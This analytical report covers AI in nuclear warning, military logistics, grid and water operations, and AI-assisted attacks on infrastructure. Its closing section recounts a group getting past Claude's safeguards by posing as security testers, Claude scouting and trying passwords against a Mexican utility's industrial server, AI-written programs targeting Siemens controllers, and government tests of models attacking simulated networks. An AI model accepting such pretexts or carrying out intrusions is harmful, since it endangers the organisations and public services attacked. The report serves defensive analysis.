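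Petrov's reasoning worked because it didn't depend on the sensor that had failed. An AI system that only reads the same sensor faster would repeat the error sooner. As in targeting, a warning needs confirmation from an independent source, such as ground radar when the warning comes from a satellite.

This problem is worse than it is for Maven because nuclear attacks are so rare. A warning system that checked for an attack every minute and raised a false alarm only once in ten million checks would still raise one about every 19 years. No nuclear power has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so every such alarm to date would have been false. Developers also have no recordings of a real attack to train the software on. They have to use test launches and simulations, which may leave out whatever causes the next false alarm.

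In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no means of verification. By August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made such a commitment in some form, according to Jensen and colleagues. The seven are the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The count includes past statements, so it doesn't show whether Donald Trump's administration has renewed Biden's commitment.

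These promises cover the decision to launch, but not the software that detects an attack, estimates its size or drafts the possible responses. A president could make the final decision personally but have only a few minutes and a single AI-generated assessment to base it on. Human control would mean more if states also promised that a launch decision would never rest on an AI warning alone, and that an officer would see the raw sensor data before the president saw the software's conclusion.

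## Supplying and repairing forces

Every military operation depends on working vehicles and well-stocked warehouses. AI helps predict which parts will fail and decide what supplies to send where. Logistics is often seen as the safe use of military AI because a wrong forecast sends a part to the wrong base, which is less harmful than striking civilians by mistake.

### Predicting which parts will fail

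Predictive maintenance means replacing a part shortly before it would fail, rather than after it breaks or on a fixed schedule even if it still works. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) gives the example of a tyre. A fixed schedule might require a new one every 30,000 miles or three years, while a predictive system uses sensor readings and past data to estimate the best time to replace it.

The US Air Force uses PANDA, the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant, developed with the software company C3 AI, to predict when aircraft parts will need maintenance. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PANDA*, the system uses aircraft sensor readings and maintenance history, and AI helps clean up the records. Some models use past failures to estimate when a component will wear out, while others check the sensor readings for signs of deterioration.

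PANDA produces a recommendation or an alert about a component, and maintenance staff decide whether to inspect the part, replace it or leave it alone. The system succeeds if fewer parts fail unexpectedly and more aircraft are ready to fly, without mechanics replacing too many good parts.

In 2023 PANDA covered 16 types of aircraft and routinely produced more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Rapid Sustainment Office’s CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit earns Air Force System*. That number does not measure how many of the alerts were right. The Air Force later raised the contract's ceiling to $450 million, GovConWire reports, but the first order under it was worth $13 million, according to C3 AI.

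### What has changed since GAO's 2022 audit

The Pentagon first told the armed services to adopt predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that the services had pilot projects but were not regularly replacing parts based on predictions.

Some early results were impressive. Sensors on an Army Apache helicopter may have saved two lives by detecting a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within hours. The Air Force estimated that it had saved $5 million on ten B-1 bombers in two years, and $1.2 million on eight C-5 cargo aircraft by avoiding 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance. The C-5 figure works out at more than $14,000 an hour, so it presumably includes much more than mechanics' wages.

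The services generally had no specific way to measure whether predictions caused such improvements. The Navy was an exception, with a goal of cutting unplanned repairs on F/A-18 fighters from 40 percent of maintenance in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025. But this share can fall even if the predictions prevent no breakdowns. If mechanics do 40 unplanned repairs among 100 jobs and then add 100 predictive jobs, the share drops to 20 percent while the number of unplanned repairs stays the same.

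Predictions also help only if people act on them. On the destroyer USS Mason, the crew ignored the software's prompts during the first demonstration, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. The crew acted on more prompts in a second demonstration, after developers had corrected the algorithms and the crew had received coaching. The Air Force had no additional spare parts for acting on predictions about the KC-135 tanker aircraft.

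By January 2026, GAO had closed nine of its 16 recommendations. Every service had put an office in charge of predictive maintenance. Six of the seven open recommendations ask the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force to measure or monitor results. The Air Force had expected to finish its metrics by December 2025, but GAO had received no update. By then, PANDA had been the Air Force's official system for more than two years.

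The Air Force also remains short of $14 billion worth of spares, and the number of aircraft it cannot fly for lack of parts has risen 87 percent in seven years, according to Military Times' *US Air Force has a $14 billion supply hole, service officials say* (2026). Closing the gap would take three to five years of sustained funding, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Spare Parts Assurance A Three-to-Five-Year Effort*. In October 2026 Lieutenant General Linda Hurry, who runs the command responsible for Air Force supplies, still described linking PANDA's predictions to the supply chain as a goal, as The Vanguard USA's *Air Force just starting CCA drone sustainment planning* reports. Better forecasts can help the Air Force choose the right parts to buy, but it would still need the money to buy them.

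### When false alarms cost more than they save

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 parts of one kind and 20 are about to fail. Software catches 16 of these (80 percent) and raises a false alarm on 49 of the 980 good parts (5 percent). A planned replacement costs $20,000, and a failure in service costs $200,000.

Each catch saves $180,000, so the 16 catches save $2.88 million. The 49 false alarms cost $0.98 million, which leaves a gain of $1.90 million. With a false-alarm rate of 15 percent, mechanics replace 147 good parts for $2.94 million, and the gain disappears:

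| | No predictions | 5% false alarms | 15% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in service | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Good parts replaced | 0 | 49 | 147 |
| Spares needed | 20 | 69 | 167 |
| Cost of failures | $4.00 million | $0.80 million | $0.80 million |
| Cost of planned replacements | $0 | $1.30 million | $3.26 million |
| Total cost | $4.00 million | $2.10 million | $4.06 million |

If replacing a part costs $20,000 and a failure costs $200,000, replacement saves money only when the part's chance of failing is above 10 percent. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, 16 of the 65 flagged parts, or 25 percent, are about to fail. With a rate of 15 percent, it is 16 of 163, or just under 10 percent, which is too few to justify replacing them all on cost alone. Replacing a gearbox is justified at a much lower chance of failure if that failure could kill the crew.

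Inspecting flagged parts first can save most of the money wasted on false alarms. If an inspection costs $2,000 and is always correct, checking all 163 parts costs $326,000, and the gain at 15 percent false alarms is about $2.55 million. But a real inspection will sometimes pass a part that is about to fail.

The number of spares may matter more than their cost. A fleet already short of parts may not have 69 spares, let alone 167, and any spare fitted to a healthy aircraft is unavailable for repairing a broken one. Workshops can test the removed parts and return good ones to stock, but this takes time.

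Testing removed parts is the best way to find out how many alarms were false. Without these tests, nobody knows whether a part would have failed, and the programme can count every early replacement as a prevented breakdown.

As with image recognition, a single accuracy figure is a poor measure. Gazzetta's *Οι Αμερικανοί πεζοναύτες επιστρατεύουν την AI* ("US Marines enlist AI") reports second-hand that Marine Lieutenant General William Swan cited almost 90 percent accuracy as a benchmark for useful tools. In the example, 980 of the 1,000 parts are fine, so software that never flagged anything would be 98 percent accurate but miss every failure.

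### Deciding what to send where

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) buys and stores most of the consumable goods that US forces use, from clothing and fuel to repair parts. Models use planning data, including past orders and suppliers' delivery times, to estimate how many of each item units will order and how long suppliers will take to deliver. Planners accept or change these estimates, which then determine what the agency buys. Good planning gets units what they need on time without filling warehouses with items nobody orders.

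This is hard even in peacetime. *Transforming defense logistics planning* (Bella, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of the agency's five million items average no orders a year. For 70 percent of the items it stocks, suppliers take more than six months to deliver. The agency plans adequately for about 60 percent of items, but buys too much of 20 percent and too little of another 20 percent. Its published forecast is three percentage points less accurate than assuming that past demand will repeat.

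One reason is the bullwhip effect, in which steady use looks erratic further up the supply chain. If soldiers use ten of a part every week but the Army orders 130 once a quarter, the agency gets no orders for months and then a large one. The agency can plan for steady demand if the Army shares its weekly usage figures.

Bella describes three projects to improve the agency's planning:

| Project | Reported result | What the agency did with it |
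|---|---|---|
| Using the Army's own consumption data for Bradley fighting vehicles | In simulations, 8% better accuracy for fast-moving items, but no improvement for almost 80% of items | Changed the forecasts for items that seemed to benefit in July 2025 |
| Forecasting demand with machine learning | In simulations, $102 million less over-forecasting across 50,000 items and 3.5% better accuracy | Revived the 2019 project in July 2025 |
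| Predicting suppliers' delivery times | An estimated 32-day reduction in error | Changed 165,000 delivery times in March 2025 |

The delivery-time model was the agency's first machine-learning project to affect business decisions. Planners did not accept all of its recommendations, and Bella recalls "countless late night phone calls" about exceptions. The agency could check whether the exceptions helped by comparing the model's and the planner's estimates with each actual delivery date. Human input doesn't always help; forecasts from the armed services improve only a quarter of the agency's statistical forecasts.

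The agency also buys forecasts from industry. In February 2026, GE Aerospace, working with Palantir, won a contract to predict which J85 engine parts the Air Force will need, according to Airforce Technology's *GE wins first digital TrueChoice Defense deal for J85 engine*. GE also had a $394 million contract from 2020 to supply J85 parts. A company that sells parts can profit from a forecast that is too high, so the agency should check whether the forecasts tend to overestimate demand. The agency also faces the wider risk of relying on a few suppliers.

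### Ukraine's drone deliveries

Ukraine's experience shows that an army can speed up supply with better records, without AI. In January 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that software from the German company SAP had automated the distribution of drones to units. The manual system had suffered from duplicate requests and outdated data. Fedorov, who didn't mention AI, said drones now got from warehouse to unit in about a day, two to three times faster than before, according to UNN's *Drone distribution in the Armed Forces of Ukraine digitized*.

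On another Ukrainian platform, DOT-Chain Defence, units choose equipment themselves and pay with state funds. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, the platform delivered more than 500,000 items in seven months, and goods already in manufacturers' warehouses took about ten days on average to arrive. Units can use knowledge of the front that a central forecast may lack, but the units that order most skilfully may not be those in greatest need.

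### Bad records, wartime demand and enemy interference

Errors in maintenance records can make predictions of part failure wrong. When spares run out, mechanics sometimes take a working part from one aircraft to repair another. If they log the removal as a failure, the model will underestimate how long the part lasts. A sign of such errors is a part that is repeatedly recorded as failed but works when a workshop tests it.

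A forecast based on peacetime orders can also fail when a war starts. Suppose units use ten pumps a month. The warehouse holds 60, another ten arrive each month, and the manufacturer needs six months to deliver a larger order. War raises consumption to 30 a month. Even if the agency orders more on the first day, the warehouse is empty after three months, and units are short of 60 pumps by the end of the sixth. If planners wait two months before ordering to see whether the increase is temporary, the shortage reaches 100 by the end of the eighth month.

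Reducing stock for efficiency can make this worse. Bella notes that optimising stock across a supply chain has cut some companies' inventories by as much as 35 percent, which would amount to almost $6 billion for the agency. With 35 percent fewer pumps in stock, the warehouse would be empty in about two months, and the six-month shortage would rise from 60 pumps to 81. In peacetime, planners can run the forecast with wartime consumption to see which items would run out first.

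Supply data can also reveal an operation. An enemy who sees blood, bridging equipment and cold-weather clothing heading for the same port can guess much of the plan. Federal News Network (2026) describes a Pentagon tool that pools logistics data from the services and commands for AI analysis. Pooling helps planners spot a disruption that affects both food and fuel, but an intruder could also learn more from a single break-in.

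An enemy might falsify data rather than steal it, which is a form of data poisoning. If a base has 50 batteries and an intruder changes the record to 500, the software may send the next shipment elsewhere. Public information is even easier to fake. According to European Security & Defence (2024), a simulation tool that the company Pathway built for a NATO command in 2024 combines military data with traffic alerts, social media and press coverage. Several fake posts about a collapsed bridge might send a convoy on a detour. Counting the batteries or checking the bridge in person would expose the false information.

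### Is logistics the safe use of military AI?

Logistics errors usually take effect more slowly than targeting errors and are easier to reverse, so there is good reason to try new AI tools in warehouses before using them to choose targets.

Repair is a partial exception, because a wrong decision about an aircraft part can kill the crew. The danger is greatest when software leads mechanics to do less maintenance. An unnecessary inspection does not make the aircraft less safe, but if a model overestimates how long a gearbox will last, nobody may inspect it until it fails. The services have already used predictive methods to adjust some maintenance intervals, including those for the main rotor gearboxes of Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters. Officials told GAO that mechanics must not neglect safety-critical scheduled work and must be sure of the analysis before extending an interval.

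The Army also has a chatbot that helps soldiers diagnose and repair equipment, according to DVIDS's *Army Senior Sustainer urges speed, innovation*. If it gives a wrong repair step, a vehicle may still start but break down weeks later, when nobody connects the fault with the advice.

Small errors in supply can accumulate across thousands of items. If a model sets delivery times one month too short, the agency will end up ten short of every part that units use ten times a month. Each shortage will look like an ordinary late delivery. The Army was already waiting for 34,000 overdue orders of repair parts in February 2026, so a few hundred more could easily go unnoticed.

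Managers can catch this kind of error by adding up the results for all items that share a model and checking whether the forecasts are mostly too high or mostly too low. Bella reports that the Defense Logistics Agency's forecasts are on average 15 percent too high, which ties up money in stock it doesn't need. Forecasts that were too low would save money every year until a war used up the stock, and replacements for most stocked items would then take more than six months to arrive.

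## Running power, water and transport

A power grid stores very little of the electricity it carries, so generation has to match demand from second to second. Water systems have more slack, because a full tank can supply a town for hours. An army can keep six months of spare parts in a warehouse, so its logistics agency has far longer to correct a bad AI forecast, but power and water operators usually find out about one much sooner.

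### What operators use AI for

Grid operators use AI to forecast demand, wind and solar output and the behaviour of batteries. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that meets about 90 percent of the state's electricity demand. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts demand from large customers, such as bitcoin miners, that can cut their consumption quickly. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. The tool averages predictions from seven models, and an eighth adds forecasts for some extreme weather. Averaging reduces the effect of one bad model, but models trained on the same historical data can all be wrong about a day unlike any in that data.

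ERCOT is also developing software to find the causes of unusual electricity prices. Most of these prices came from wrong data fed into the program that decides which power plants run. The existing checks are slow, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT reports that the new tool is faster in early results.

Transport for London tested camera software at Willesden Green station for a year from October 2022, to spot falls, people near the tracks and fare dodging. The software produced more than 44,000 alerts, and staff received about 19,000 of them in real time, or 52 a day. It wrongly flagged some children as fare dodgers when they followed their parents through the gates.

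One of the clearest results comes from Flint, Michigan, which had to replace its lead water pipes but had poor records of where they were. Researchers built a model that ranked homes by how likely they were to have one. In 2017, when the city used the model, roughly 70 percent of excavations found a pipe that needed replacing. In 2018 a new contractor stopped using it, and the share fell to about 15 percent. The crews also dug in different places, so the model may not explain the whole drop. But every excavation showed whether a prediction was right, and AI projects can rarely check predictions so directly.

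Control-room staff may soon get help from language models. ERCOT suggests that these could recommend actions in an emergency, such as cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid, but it also urges caution, partly because the models have a poor grasp of physical principles. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, is firmer, advising that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". ERCOT's idea doesn't strictly conflict with this advice, since a person would still decide. But an operator with two minutes to prevent a blackout has little time to check the recommendation, and automation bias makes it hard to reject.

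It is hard to tell how far adoption has gone. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that Santee Cooper, a utility owned by the state of South Carolina, is moving to AI-driven forecasting with Google, and that a New York audit of utilities' use of AI warned of "growing dependency". *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. PJM, the largest US grid operator, had a more sobering experience, at least up to late 2024. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that the technology has enormous potential but will take time to deliver it. Adoption at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is hindered because much of its data is incomplete or scattered and few of its staff have training in machine learning.

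### Advice, limited targets or direct control

The most important choice is how much the software may do without a person. Suppose a pump fills a tank that supplies a town:

| Role of the AI | What the AI does | What staff do | What an independent safety system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Recommends pumping at night, when power is cheap | Accept or reject the advice | Stops the pump if the tank is about to overflow |
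| Sets targets within fixed limits | Chooses a water level between 60 and 90 percent, which an ordinary controller then maintains | Set the limits and watch the results | Stops the pump if the controller or the target fails |
| Acts directly | Starts the pump and opens valves | Step in if they notice a problem in time | May be the only protection against a burst pipe |

An independent safety system works even if the AI and the main controller both fail. It may be a float switch that cuts power to a pump when the tank is full, a valve that opens when pressure gets too high, or a brake that stops a train after it passes a red signal. It needs its own sensor. If the pump's cutoff switch and the AI used the same level gauge and it stuck at 70 percent, both would let the tank overflow.

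Safety systems don't prevent bad decisions within the permitted range. Suppose a town's water tank lasts ten hours when full and has a lower limit of 60 percent. An AI that minimizes electricity use may keep the tank at that limit for weeks without setting off an alarm. If the supply main then bursts and repairs take eight hours, the town has no water for the last two. A limit of 90 percent would have prevented the shortage with an hour to spare, but engineers may have chosen 60 percent long before anyone installed the AI.

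Operators have the least time to correct a mistake when AI controls equipment directly. CISA and its partners warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and advise operators to limit active control by AI unless a person can intervene. Some programmable logic controllers already run small trained models for tasks such as balancing loads. A person cannot approve the fastest actions, such as disconnecting a faulty power line, which has to happen in a fraction of a second. Conventional automation has done this job for decades and engineers can test it exhaustively, so there is little reason to give it to AI.

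### When a forecast error exceeds the reserve

Suppose demand on a grid reaches 50,000 megawatts (MW), and the operator has 1,500 MW of generation in reserve in case the forecast is too low. The figures are illustrative:

| Day | Forecast error | Generation missing | Result after using the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 1,000 MW | 500 MW left over |
| At the limit | 3% | 1,500 MW | Nothing left over |
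| Unlike the training data | 5% | 2,500 MW | 1,000 MW short |

On the last of these days, the operator has to import power, pay large customers to stop using it, or cut off 2 percent of demand.

The forecast's average error barely reflects this risk. If the error is 2 percent on 364 days and 5 percent on one, the average for the year is 2.01 percent. A manager who sees only the average would notice almost no difference between a year with a blackout and a year without one. The size and direction of the errors on the worst days are much more informative.

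Errors in demand and wind forecasts can also add up. If demand is 1,000 MW above forecast and wind farms deliver 9,000 MW instead of a predicted 10,000 MW, the grid is short 2,000 MW. A 1,500 MW reserve would then be 500 MW too small, even though neither forecast was especially bad. A cold spell can cause both errors, because it can raise demand for heating and freeze turbines. In February 2021 extreme cold in Texas drove up demand and disabled so many power plants that ERCOT ordered cuts of up to 20,000 MW, more than any realistic forecasting reserve would have covered.

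One remedy is to hold more reserve on risky days. Software could learn which weather patterns lead to large errors and warn operators, which ERCOT lists as a possible future use. If reserve costs $10 per megawatt per hour, doubling it from 1,500 to 3,000 MW costs an extra $360,000 a day. That would be $3.6 million for ten risky days, compared with $131 million for the whole year.

The warning software has the same weakness as the forecast because it is also trained on past weather. Operators can partly compensate by adding reserve whenever tomorrow's predicted temperature is outside the range in the training data, regardless of the model's confidence.

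### Failures of automation so far

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a major power, water or transport outage to an AI system. According to the American Public Power Association (2026), the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid standards, found that the grid performed reliably in 2025, although new risks are shrinking the margin for error. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because when software advises and a person decides, investigators may record a bad forecast as the operator's mistake.

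Conventional software has caused or worsened serious failures. In August 2003 an alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without any warning. Operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was stable while one transmission line after another failed, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. An AI fault detector could fail in the same way, so it needs a regular test signal that staff expect to see.

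In August 2023, Britain's air traffic control software shut itself down because it could not handle a flight plan containing two places with the same code. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and also shut down. Staff had to process flight plans by hand, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. Using a second copy of an AI model as a backup would likewise not protect against an input that the model cannot handle.

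### CISA's four principles

The voluntary guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 is the most detailed official advice on AI in operational technology.

The first principle is to understand AI. Operators should know that a model can become less accurate as equipment or processes change, which engineers call drift. For example, a model at a water plant may drift when the plant switches to a different treatment chemical, even though the software still works as designed. False alarms can distract staff, and staff who rely on AI may forget how to run the equipment without it. The agencies recommend that workers learn to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or what they can see and hear themselves.

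The second principle is to consider whether AI belongs in the control system at all, since an established tool may do the job. The agencies give the example of software meant to predict a generator's failure 30 days ahead. Before buying it, the operator sets targets, including 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs. Setting targets first is good practice, but the only risk the agencies mention in the example is replacing equipment too early, not missing a failure. The principle also covers suppliers, whose contracts should require them to disclose any AI in their products, state how they use the operator's data and let the operator switch AI features off.

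The third principle covers governance and testing. The operator decides who is responsible for what, tests the system on separate equipment before connecting it to the real process, and sets a level of performance below which the plant switches back to non-AI control. The agencies concede that current international AI standards mostly suit office computers.

The fourth principle is oversight and safe failure. Operators should log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from any employee's. They should compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults, because most alarms can be false when real faults are rare. Each emergency plan should include a way to bypass the AI and continue with ordinary automation or by hand.

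The agencies also prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI but gives it no permanent way back in. An intruder who takes over the AI then has no direct path to the pumps. This suits software that only advises, but an outside system that sets targets needs some return path, so moving from advice to control removes part of this protection. An operator can switch the AI off for a shift on a quiet day to test whether staff can still run the plant by hand.

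### Rules and standards still to come

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a guide to trustworthy AI for critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out the plan in April in *Concept Note*. One of their examples is optimisation software that loses performance gradually in bad conditions and alerts a supervisor, rather than failing suddenly. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which covers control systems, announces a revised draft with more on water systems, freight rail and network monitoring. NIST invited comments until 30 November.

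The power industry is developing its own tests for AI. In August, the electricity research institute EPRI (2026) launched a project with more than 25 founding members to produce an open-source assessment toolkit. The toolkit will classify AI systems by how autonomously they act and list the ways they can fail.

Binding rules are more limited. As of August 2026, no US state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). Arizona's commission had gone furthest, by asking electricity, gas and water companies how they use AI. NERC's cybersecurity standards do apply to AI with access to important grid systems. They require operators to control and document changes, which is difficult when a supplier updates its model every few weeks.

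The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI until December 2027. These requirements cover AI used as a safety component in running road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. AI that forecasts demand may fall outside that category, even though a bad forecast can leave a city short of power.

ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The change is confusing, because a future federal guide to "super intelligence" in waterworks may be about ordinary AI, such as a program that schedules pumps.

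### Data centres as load, dependency and target

Data centres can destabilise a grid even if every AI model in them works perfectly. When the voltage dips, their equipment may switch to backup power to protect the computers. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch almost simultaneously, removing roughly 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. Generation then exceeded demand, which pushes up the grid's frequency and can damage equipment. The operator needs power plants to produce less in that situation, so a reserve of spare generation doesn't help until the data centres reconnect. If all 1,500 MW of demand came back at once, it would use up the entire reserve in the earlier example.

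NERC issued its highest level of alert about such loads in May 2026. Its models could not predict how 77 percent of the data-centre demand it examined (25,504 of 33,282 MW) would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. Grid operators therefore can't plan for what these centres would do, though the centres would not necessarily all disconnect. Besides sudden drops, NERC has seen demand swing up and down within seconds, too fast for staff to respond, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026).

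Much of the remedy is for data centre owners to share information they already have. EE Power's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* lists what grid companies should collect, including the voltage at which a centre disconnects, how its backup power works and when it reconnects. Engineers can use this information to simulate a fault before one happens and ask some centres to stay connected longer or reconnect in stages.

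A draft mandatory standard would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines, but in mid-October it still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, objects to rules that single out one industry. The objection is fair in principle, since any large customer can disconnect suddenly. But NERC (2026) warns that computing loads could grow exponentially over the next four years. A rule written for factories also may not suit equipment that can drop its demand within seconds.

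Infrastructure operators also depend on data centres. In October 2025 a fault in an automated system at Amazon Web Services in Virginia disrupted apps, banks and government websites in several countries for hours. Two water companies that buy forecasts from different suppliers may not know that both suppliers rent computers from the same cloud provider. Grid operators have some protection, because NERC's security standards make it hard to run critical systems in the cloud. ERCOT lists this as an obstacle to using machine learning and suggests that the standards' definitions may need revising. If regulators loosen the definitions, they should require operators to keep at least a crude forecasting method that runs on their own computers.

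Data centres in the Gulf reportedly came under attack during the 2026 Iran war. A missile or drone strike on a data centre can cut off many customers' software at once, without anyone breaking into a network. Cloud companies often keep a second copy of a service in a nearby building, which protects against a fire or a power cut. A utility in a war zone needs its copy much further away, and a control room that can keep operating if its connection to the cloud fails.

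## Defending essential services against AI-assisted attacks

Attackers trying to shut off a town's water supply remotely usually have to get through several computers first, and the operator has a chance to stop them at each one.

### From the office network to physical harm

An attacker who wants to empty a town's water tank typically starts in the water company's office network, for instance with a stolen password. The attacker then explores the network, collects more passwords and takes over more computers. Next, the attacker has to find a connection to the operational technology and get through it. Even then, the attacker has to work out which controller runs which pump and keep the pump off for hours despite alarms, safety devices and staff.

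Many attackers go no further than the office computers because spies and extortionists can usually find what they want there. But some utilities connect their controllers directly to the internet, so an attacker can reach them without going through the office computers.

Evidence that AI helps is much stronger for the early stages:

| Stage | Public evidence about AI |
|---|---|
| Entering a network | In a controlled trial, AI helped beginners most with the first steps |
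| Taking over more computers | AI did much of the work in real attacks |
| Finding the way to the controls | AI found a likely route within hours in a real attack |
| Getting into the controls | AI failed in that attack, but a model has completed a simulated industrial attack, and real attackers aim AI-written programs at exposed controllers |
| Causing lasting physical harm | No confirmed case |

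### Attacks in which AI took part

In September 2025, Anthropic caught a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations. The company calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and some of the break-ins succeeded (The Hacker News, 2025). The group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm testing defences, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

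Anthropic says Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of a cyber espionage campaign by itself. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that this claim met with scepticism. Even if the figure is right, the campaign might have failed without the 10 to 20 percent that people did. The group was collecting intelligence, so the case doesn't show whether AI can help attackers stop a pump.

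The attack on the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico, came closer to the controls. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's material and published its findings in April. It asked Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, to examine the utility material. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them attack programs written by AI.

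The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and had Claude gather information about it. Claude found a server that linked the office to industrial equipment and identified it as a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in the equipment's controls. It then studied the supplier's documentation, listed likely passwords and tried them on the server's login page. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the controls.

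Claude also wrote a 17,000-line attack program and kept repairing it as parts failed. Dragos estimates that AI cut days or weeks of work to hours, but nobody ran the same attack without AI to measure the difference. The methods were old and publicly known, and Dragos concludes that current models add no new ability to attack industrial equipment.

Dragos also argues that prevention is becoming less effective and that utilities need monitoring, which it sells. In Monterrey, however, prevention worked because the attacker could not get past the password. The utility was somewhat lucky, since the login page required only one password and a factory-set one might have let the attacker in.

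On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI and two other US agencies warned about attackers who target industrial controllers directly. According to *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers search the internet for exposed or poorly protected Siemens controllers. They use AI to write programs that look like ordinary monitoring software but exploit known flaws or weak logins. These programs can read and change a controller's settings.

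The agencies think the attackers are exploring and practising to cause disruption later. They don't name the attackers, count the victims or report any physical damage. They say AI dramatically reduces the skill and time such an attack takes, but they give no measurements and don't explain how they know that AI wrote the programs.

The devices under threat include safety controllers, which are supposed to shut equipment down when the main controls fail. If the main and safety controllers are on the same network, an intruder may be able to tamper with both. A simple float switch doesn't have this weakness because it has no network connection.

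Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that, together, the accounts had used AI for all 14 categories in a standard list of attack tactics, from scouting a target to the final damage. But Anthropic picked accounts with detailed records, which may not be typical. Asking Claude for help with a tactic also doesn't mean the help was useful.

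### The Minnesota water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, hackers attacked operational technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The water plant in Braham went offline, and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible. Plymouth had communication failures at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, which staff operated manually. South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept their services running after the attack affected automated controls, according to The Hacker News (2026). Braham got through the outage because of its water tower, Stengle and Tucker (2026) report in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*.

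It isn't established that AI played any part in the attacks on Minnesota's water systems. US intelligence agencies think Iran was probably responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). Braham's mayor told The Bond Buyer that the hackers came in through two internet ports that many of the state's water systems used, and that every system on those ports was hit. An attacker doesn't need AI to hit dozens of towns in two days when they all share the same opening. Six other states reported similar attacks.

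The warning about Siemens controllers came three weeks later and doesn't mention Minnesota, so it isn't evidence that AI wrote the programs used there. Tom's Hardware reported that US agencies had also issued an alert in April, after Iranian attacks on internet-connected controllers. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University considers small utilities especially vulnerable because they have few security staff and little money.

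### Tests of AI hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has AI models attack simulated networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's office network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Another simulation, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the first model to complete the office network, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI then tested a newer version of the same model, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

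| Model | Office network completed | Industrial network completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No result given |

The first version got stuck in the office part of the industrial network, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts, which shows that a model can complete at least one such simulation. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

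The simulations were also easier to attack than real networks. The models started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. This matters because a model that can keep trying will eventually succeed. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance, at least one of five attempts will succeed 83 percent of the time. If a defender notices half of the failed attempts and ends the attack on noticing one, the attacker's overall chance drops to 46 percent, even with unlimited attempts. If the defender notices nine in ten, it drops to 32 percent.

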